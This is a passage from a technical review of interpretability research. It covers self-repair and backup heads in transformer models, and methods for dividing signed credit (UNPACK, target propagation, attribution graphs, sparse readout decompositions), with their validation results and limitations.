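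A quadratic through the same three points fit better than a line, reducing the squared prediction error, weighted by measurement precision, to about a sixth. The response bends measurably, but allowing for the bend changes the typical slope by at most 2.5%. This is good evidence against a switch that stays off until the signal is gone, though Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show the response is exactly linear. Beyond λ = −1, where the activations exceed those that the statements produce naturally, most of the responses level off and the line no longer fits.

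The example's change from opposition to support is also atypical, since only 21 of the 68 directions cross zero within the natural range. The strongest counterweight in Qwen contributes about −2.9 on average in the intact model and, according to its fitted line, still opposes the answer when the core's signal is fully reversed.

Ahmad and colleagues also tested whether the slopes were related to the model's weights. They measured how closely the core's output vector aligned with each direction's input weights, relative to random directions in the same layer. Stronger alignment went with larger slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models, which makes it less likely that the slopes are a by-product of the intervention. However, alignment correlated about as well with the size of a direction's contribution in the intact model, and it doesn't distinguish a counterweight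 from a relay.

### The law on the name task

The true-or-false experiments cover one task with one answer position, and the researchers chose the directions. Ahmad and colleagues ran an independent test on GPT-2 Small, using the heads that earlier work had identified in the name task. They applied doses to the name movers L9H6 and L9H9, using pairs of prompts with the two names swapped. Ten of the other identified heads are in later layers, so their outputs can change in response.

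Seven of the ten heads met the criteria for the law, and all seven were counterweights. They were the copy-suppression head L10H7, five backup heads and the remaining name mover, L10H0. L10H7 had a slope of −0.89, and the next steepest slope was −0.13. So the main counterweight on this task is a head that McDougall and colleagues had already explained.

The count of seven depends somewhat on including the intact model in the fit. When Ahmad and colleagues left it out, two of the later heads no longer had reliable slopes, and a head that comes too early to respond appeared to have a reliable slope.

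The other suppression head, L11H10, was the one clear exception to the straight line because its response first fell and then rose. Ahmad and colleagues suspected that it was responding largely to L10H7, which was itself changing. When they applied the dose to L10H7 as well as the two name movers, L11H10's response became almost straight and its slope nearly quadrupled. A head's apparent response to a removal can therefore depend on which other heads can also change.

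### Do the accounts conflict?

The law covers more than the weakening of opposition, the first source in Gupta and colleagues' accounting, because a counterweight has a negative slope but its contribution need not be negative. For example, a counterweight with own = 0.5 and γ = −0.5 contributes nothing in the intact model and 0.5 when the signal is gone. Gupta and colleagues would count this increase under B, with the remaining components that contribute more.

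*Conditional Co-Ablation* calls such a component a dormant backup. It proves that measurements of single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Its method for finding backups therefore measures how much the model's output changes when each head is removed, first with the name movers present and then without them, and ranks the heads by the increase. In GPT-2 Small, a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. With the best score based only on the intact model, the figure was 67%.

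Two controls support this result. Removing other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage didn't reveal the backups, so the response is specific to the name movers. Freezing the normalisation scale raised the success rate from 94% to 98% by suppressing irrelevant increases in other heads.

All of this is consistent with the dose law, because a component can be inactive in the intact model and still have a steady slope. The backup heads' response also grew as the researchers removed one, two and then three name movers, which wouldn't happen if the backup heads responded only once all the name movers were gone. But three steps are too few to establish that the response is proportional.

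The conflict over normalisation is more serious, because rescaling changes every remaining contribution, regardless of the components' slopes. Rescaling adds about 0.14 logits in GPT-2 XL and accounts for all the repair of last-layer heads in Pythia. Ahmad and colleagues checked for the effect in three of their models and found that it explained at most 4.5% of the change in the strongest directions. But they replaced one natural activation with another or exaggerated the replacement, which doesn't necessarily reduce the residual stream's norm, and they state that the check doesn't carry over to deletion. Ablation as researchers usually perform it therefore changes the remaining contributions through at least two mechanisms.

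The size of the backup response also differs between studies. In Ahmad and colleagues' test, the slopes of the seven backup heads add up to −0.32, including two that were too small to be reliable. Lowering the dose from 1 to 0 should therefore raise the heads' combined contribution by about 0.32 logits. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports a rise of 1.11 for its eight backup heads. The discrepancy may arise because Ahmad and colleagues remove only the difference between the names in two name movers and leave the third free to respond, while *Conditional Co-Ablation* deletes everything that all three write. Some backup heads are also in layer 9 with the name movers, where Ahmad and colleagues' dose can't affect them. Still, the law does not yet account for the backup response that first drew attention to self-repair.

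Gupta and colleagues found that the backup heads in Pythia don't respond to losing their direct input, which limits the law in another way. These heads could still fit a straight line, because a slope measured as a total effect can include indirect routes. But alignment with the core's output captures only the direct route, so it may miss the components that matter most for repair.

Ahmad and colleagues explain how particular directions respond, but their explanation does not account for the whole gap between predicted and observed loss. In Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, the responding directions restored only 6% to 11% of the margin that the intervention on the core had destroyed. The selection by truth-related words excluded other directions, which may restore more of it or behave differently. Ahmad and colleagues leave open the possibility that some components have no slope in the intact model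 and become active only after an ablation.

A direct test would reduce the output of the three name movers in small steps, from full strength to zero, and measure all three parts of the repair at each step. The steps closest to full strength matter most, because backup heads that always respond to changes in the name movers' output should contribute more after the first small reduction, while heads that switch on only after a large loss should stay flat until then. The smallest reduction that Ahmad and colleagues tested already halves the signal.

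## Dividing signed credit among earlier layers

In Qwen3-4B, direct logit attribution gave most of the credit to the copier heads and little to the readers that feed them. Activation patching can trace credit back to the readers, but it needs a separate run for each component. Several methods try to trace credit in a single backward sweep, starting from the direct contributions and working back layer by layer through the heads and feed-forward neurons to the words of the prompt.

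### When the inputs nearly cancel

Suppose several earlier components supply a component's input, and component i supplies the signed amount r_i. The simplest rule gives each one credit in proportion to its amount:

share_i = r_i / Σ_j r_j

The shares add up to 100%, so no credit disappears. Inputs of +6 and +4 receive 60% and 40%. But inputs of +10 and −9.5 sum to only 0.5, so they receive 2,000% and −1,900%. If the second input changes to −9.9, the shares become 10,000% and −9,900%. At −10.1 the sum turns negative, and the two shares swap signs. Large shares also compound across steps, so two successive steps at 2,000% multiply the credit by 400.

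Huge shares do no harm if the credit shrinks in proportion to the sum of the inputs. Suppose a component doubles that sum and adds the result to the logit. With inputs of +10 and −9.5, it contributes 1, and the +10 receives 2,000% of that, or 20. With −9.9 instead of −9.5, it contributes 0.2, and the +10 receives 10,000% of that, which is again 20, exactly what the +10 adds to the logit. The instability comes from non-linear parts of the network, where the credit can be large even when the sum is tiny. For example, an attention head can give a position a large attention weight even if its attention score is near zero, because softmax weights depend only on how the scores differ from each other.

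The table compares three remedies with the simple rule. The floor stops the denominator from falling below 80% of the inputs' summed sizes.

| Rule | Shares of +10 and −9.5 | Shares of +10 and −9.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 2,000%, −1,900% | 10,000%, −9,900% |
| Floor on the denominator | 64%, −61% | 63%, −62% |
| Absolute values | 51%, 49% | 50%, 50% |
| Negative terms discarded | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% |

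All three are stable here. The floor keeps the signs, but the shares add up to only 3% in the first case and less than 1% in the second, so nearly all the credit is lost. Absolute values preserve the total but count negative contributions as positive. Discarding negative terms also preserves the total, but gives the same result as if the −9.5 were absent.

The floor has two less obvious drawbacks. It starts to remove credit once the negative inputs exceed a ninth of the positive ones, long before the two nearly cancel. It also limits only the size of the shares, so they still jump from about +63% and −62% to −62% and +63% when the second input passes −10.

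### Signed credit with a floor

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, use this floor in a method called UNPACK. They treat attention heads and feed-forward blocks as lookups. Each computes a weight for every entry in a list and outputs the weighted sum of the entries' values. A head's entries are the positions it can attend to, and a feed-forward block's entries are its neurons. The method works backwards from one prediction:

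1. Each component starts with its direct contribution to the target's centred logit or to a logit difference.
2. The method divides this credit among the component's entries, according to how far each entry's part of the output points along the target's direction. Entries that point the other way receive negative credit.
3. It divides each entry's credit among the earlier components that produced it. For a neuron, these are the components that wrote its input. For a head, a third of the credit goes to the components behind its query (the current position's side of the attention score), a third to those behind its key (the attended position's side), and a third to those behind the content it reads.
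4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for the earlier components, now comparing entries with the direction of the layer's own output, until all the credit reaches the embeddings.

Steps 2 and 3 use the same rule. If I is the credit to divide, recipient i receives

I_i = I · r_i / D, with D = sign(Σ_j r_j) · max(|Σ_j r_j|, β Σ_j |r_j|)

Here β is 0.8, so no single division can give a recipient more than 125% of the credit. For step 3, the method first splits a head's credit into the three equal parts.

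In the first pass through step 2, the floor removes credit that was already stable. Apart from a bias, the neurons' direct contributions add up to the block's contribution, so the simple rule would leave them unchanged. If two neurons contribute +10 and −9.5, the floor reduces them to +0.32 and −0.30. UNPACK therefore passes back the least credit from the blocks whose neurons oppose each other most.

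Chen and colleagues varied β on 15 short prompts. Without a floor, the method ranked words no better than chance, while every value from 0.2 to 2 worked about equally well. The method evidently needs a floor, but this test gives little reason to prefer one value over another.

### Do the validation tests check the signs?

In one of their three main checks, Chen and colleagues scored each component's influence on later attention or feed-forward blocks in five Pythia models, then removed the component's output from those blocks' inputs. Within a layer, the rank correlation between the score and the damage to the model's predictions ranged from 0.72 to 0.96. The method computes these unsigned scores before it divides any credit, so the result supports the underlying description of the network more than the rule for dividing signed credit.

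The next check used GPT-2 Small's name task, where path patching had already shown which heads feed which. UNPACK recovered three known connections, each with a median rank of 3 or better among heads from layer 1 onwards. It also identified the right kind of connection, ranking S-inhibition heads first among the sources of the name movers' queries but only tenth among the sources of their keys.

When Chen and colleagues included layer 0, many of its heads ranked near the top. To find out why, they compared the name prompts with similar prompts in which no name repeats. Without the repeated name, the share of credit that L3H0, a duplicate token head, sent to the S-inhibition heads fell from 4.4% to 0.2%, while the share from L0H1, in layer 0, rose from 10.8% to 14.7%. A large credit on one prompt may therefore reflect something the component does on every prompt, much as L0H2 in gelu-4l favoured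 "bottom" whatever the text was about.

For the third check, Chen and colleagues set word embeddings to zero in order of their credit and measured how the target's probability changed on 300 sentences. UNPACK scored 0.085, compared with about zero for a random order. An older method, Information Flow Routes, scored 0.084, although it never gives a negative score and does not take the target token into account. In the example with +10 and −9.5, it gives both inputs a score of zero because each is far from their sum of 0.5. A method can therefore do well on this test without identifying which inputs oppose the target.

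A smaller experiment tests the signs more directly. Because the S-inhibition heads respond to the second "John", its credit for predicting "John" should be low. In GPT-2 Small, it received +7.3% of the total positive credit, compared with +22.2% for the first "John". In prompts without a repeated name, a name in the same position received +23.9% for predicting itself and +8.7% for predicting an unrelated name. The second "John" therefore loses all of the usual copying credit and gets slightly less than an unrelated name would, although the sign is still positive. Across five Pythia models, the credit was clearly negative in three (−18.1%, −39.6% and −29.3%) and slightly positive in two. Chen and colleagues point out that there is no correct value to compare these results with, so the experiment supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

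### Propagating the target instead of the credit

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, avoid most of the division. They start with the target token's unembedding direction t and carry it backwards through the network. At each layer,

t_before = t_after + g(t_after)

where g is a linear approximation of how the layer converts changes in its input into changes along t_after. A component's score is the dot product of its output with the target vector at that point. The first term covers the path straight past the layer, and the second covers the path through it. This lets the score include indirect effects.

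This calculation multiplies inputs by slopes, so inputs of +10 and −9.5 to the same part of the network receive scores in the ratio 10 to −9.5, even though they nearly cancel. The method does use one ratio, a gate's output divided by its input in a feed-forward neuron, but this ratio always lies between 0 and 1 for the gates in Llama and similar models. The corresponding ratio for attention would be unstable, so Jantsch and colleagues use the local slope of the softmax instead.

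With this method, the scores no longer add up to the logit. On 200 factual prompts, the normalised gap between the input scores and the logit was 0.73, where zero would mean an exact match. Multiplying each input by its gradient gave a gap of 1.01. The method also depends on a choice of weights. A neuron multiplies a gate by some content, and giving full credit to both would count the product twice, so each path receives half.

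Jantsch and colleagues tested the scores by restoring a model's highest-ranked heads and neurons while the others stayed ablated. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the name task, restoring about 0.001% of the components raised the correct name's probability above 140% of its normal value. The probability fell again as they restored more components, some of which contribute negatively to the answer. They attribute this partly to approximation errors and partly to the method explaining a logit rather than a probability.

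They go further and argue that stopping at the logit makes the method structurally miss suppressive mechanisms such as the negative name movers. This seems too strong for L10H7, which directly lowers the logit of "Mary" and so should get a negative dot-product score when "Mary" is the target. The method does miss suppression of a rival token. A head that lowers the logit of "John" by 2 and leaves that of "Mary" unchanged makes "Mary" more probable but scores zero for the logit of "Mary". Propagating the difference between the two unembedding directions would give this head +2 without going through the final softmax, but it would capture suppression of only the named rival.

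### Agreement with patching on 1,024 heads

Jantsch and colleagues compared their scores with exact activation patching for all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 200 name-task prompts.

| Measure of agreement | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary correlation, all heads | 0.80 |
| Rank correlation, all heads | 0.39 |
| Overlap between the two lists of top 20 heads | 70% |
| Rank correlation, heads with a clear causal effect | 0.905 |
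| Same sign, heads with a clear causal effect | 100% |

They attribute the rank correlation of 0.39 to the roughly 900 heads with negligible effects. Slight noise can reorder these heads, and a rank correlation weights a swap among them as heavily as a swap among important heads. The high ordinary correlation fits this explanation, since a few heads with large effects dominate that measure.

However, some heads with a negligible total effect do almost nothing, while others may raise the logit along one path and lower it along another. For the second kind, a modest error on either path could produce a substantial score even though patching shows almost no effect. Comparing patching's rankings of the 900 heads on two halves of the prompts would help to separate the explanations. If the rankings differ widely, noise is enough to explain the low correlation. If they are similar, the attribution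 method is misjudging some heads.

The perfect agreement on signs is stronger evidence that backward credit can distinguish support from opposition than anything in UNPACK's main tests. But the comparison covers only one task and only heads that patching had already shown to matter. The method's advantage over patching is speed. It took 129 seconds on a reading-comprehension dataset, while patching took about an hour and a half.

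### Negative edges in attribution graphs

At the AI company Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use smaller units than heads and blocks. They train a substitute for the feed-forward blocks made of "features", units that are mostly inactive and often correspond to a recognisable concept. An attribution graph connects the features active on one prompt. The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

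A(s → t) = a_s · w(s → t)

where a_s is the activation of s, and w is the total strength of the linear paths from s to t with attention patterns and normalisation scales held fixed. A negative edge means that s lowers the input to t. The edges into a feature add up to its input, so inputs of +10 and −9.5 remain +10 and −9.5.

Ameisen and colleagues discard the signs when they decide which parts of the graph to keep. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each feature to sum to 1, so the +10 and −9.5 become 0.51 and 0.49. They then measure influence by multiplying the rescaled edges along each path to the output and adding up the products. By default, they keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of this influence, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains.

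Using absolute edge weights keeps strong opposing edges from being pruned, but it overstates the influence of a feature whose effects cancel. If a feature raises a logit through one path of strength 0.3 and lowers it through another of the same strength, its influence is 0.6 even though its net effect is zero. The pseudocode for pruning edges also returns the unsigned values, so one needs the original graph to see which remaining edges are negative.

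Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another and the effect of ablating it, averaged over 20 prompts. Their influence measure is unsigned, so they compared it with the absolute values of the ablation effects. The correlation therefore supports the sizes of the influences but does not test their signs.

The graphs include only active features, so they don't show complete suppression. In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known people suppress features for "can't answer". When the suppression is complete, neither the "can't answer" features nor the negative edges into them appear in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found this mechanism by comparing prompts about known and unknown people. The graphs also treat attention patterns as fixed, so they miss opposition that works by redirecting attention, as the S-inhibition heads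 do.

### Splitting a token margin into features

A contribution to a token margin can also hide opposition when it comes from a single component. *Sparse Readout Prism*, by He, Shen and colleagues (2026), breaks down the unembedding directions themselves. It approximates each token's direction as a common average plus a weighted sum of shared features, and records what is left over. For tokens A and B,

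margin = Σ_i (z_A,i − z_B,i) · (h · d_i) + h · (r_A − r_B)

Here h is the normalised vector that enters the unembedding, d_i is the direction of feature i, and z_A,i is the weight of that feature in A's direction. The last term is the residual, and the common average cancels. After "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", Qwen3.5-2B's logit for "bug" is 20.37 higher than its logit for "insect". The features contribute +20.43 to this difference and the residual contributes −0.06. The largest feature contributions come from several features related to software defects.

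Since h is a sum over components, the same formula can split one component's direct contribution by feature. He et al. explore this for whole layers, using the margin between "verify" and "assume". Suppose a head contributes +0.1 to the margin between "bug" and "insect". This might consist of +3.0 from software-defect features, −2.8 from insect features, and a residual of −0.1. The head would seem unimportant from its direct logit attribution alone, but it may be carrying information about both senses of the word.

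The reconstruction isn't always accurate enough to support such a reading. Across 8,009 logit differences in six models, the features alone gave the right sign 92.6% of the time, with a median relative error of 10.1% and an average error of 0.69 logits. These errors were measured on whole logit differences, but for a single component with a total of +0.1, even a small residual could determine the sign.

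### Real opposition or a product of the dictionary?

Splitting a component into finer units never reduces the opposing mass, so negative terms inside it are expected. The dictionary can even create them. Suppose the margin contains the difference between two feature directions, d_1 − d_2. Adding the same vector to both leaves the difference unchanged, but can turn contributions of +3.0 and −2.8 into +13.0 and −12.8. A trained dictionary has less freedom because its features must fit the whole vocabulary, but it still has a good deal, with 65,536 features for 2,048 coordinates in Qwen3.5-2B.

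When He and colleagues trained three dictionaries of this size from different random starting points, the matched feature directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.31 to 0.34. The groups of words behind each side of a margin were more stable, and a third dictionary recovered about 75% of the words on which the other two agreed. The claim that software terms oppose insect terms is therefore easier to defend than an exact value for any one feature.

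The contributions also vary with a word's meaning in context. On Qwen3.5-2B, He and colleagues used eight features per sense to predict the meaning of ambiguous words in new sentences, with 89.9% balanced accuracy. With shuffled training labels, accuracy was 40.8%. So the features capture real differences between contexts, but a model can represent a difference without using the two parts separately.

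Changing one term without the other would give stronger evidence that they are separate signals. For the head with +3.0 and −2.8, an experimenter could look for an earlier component whose removal eliminates the insect term but leaves the software term. They could also remove one feature's direction from the head's output, rerun the later layers, and compare the effect with that of removing random directions of the same size. Removing the direction just before the unembedding wouldn't be enough, because the result would follow from the dictionary's arithmetic. If the two terms rise and fall together under every intervention, the head is probably writing a single signal that the dictionary has split in two.
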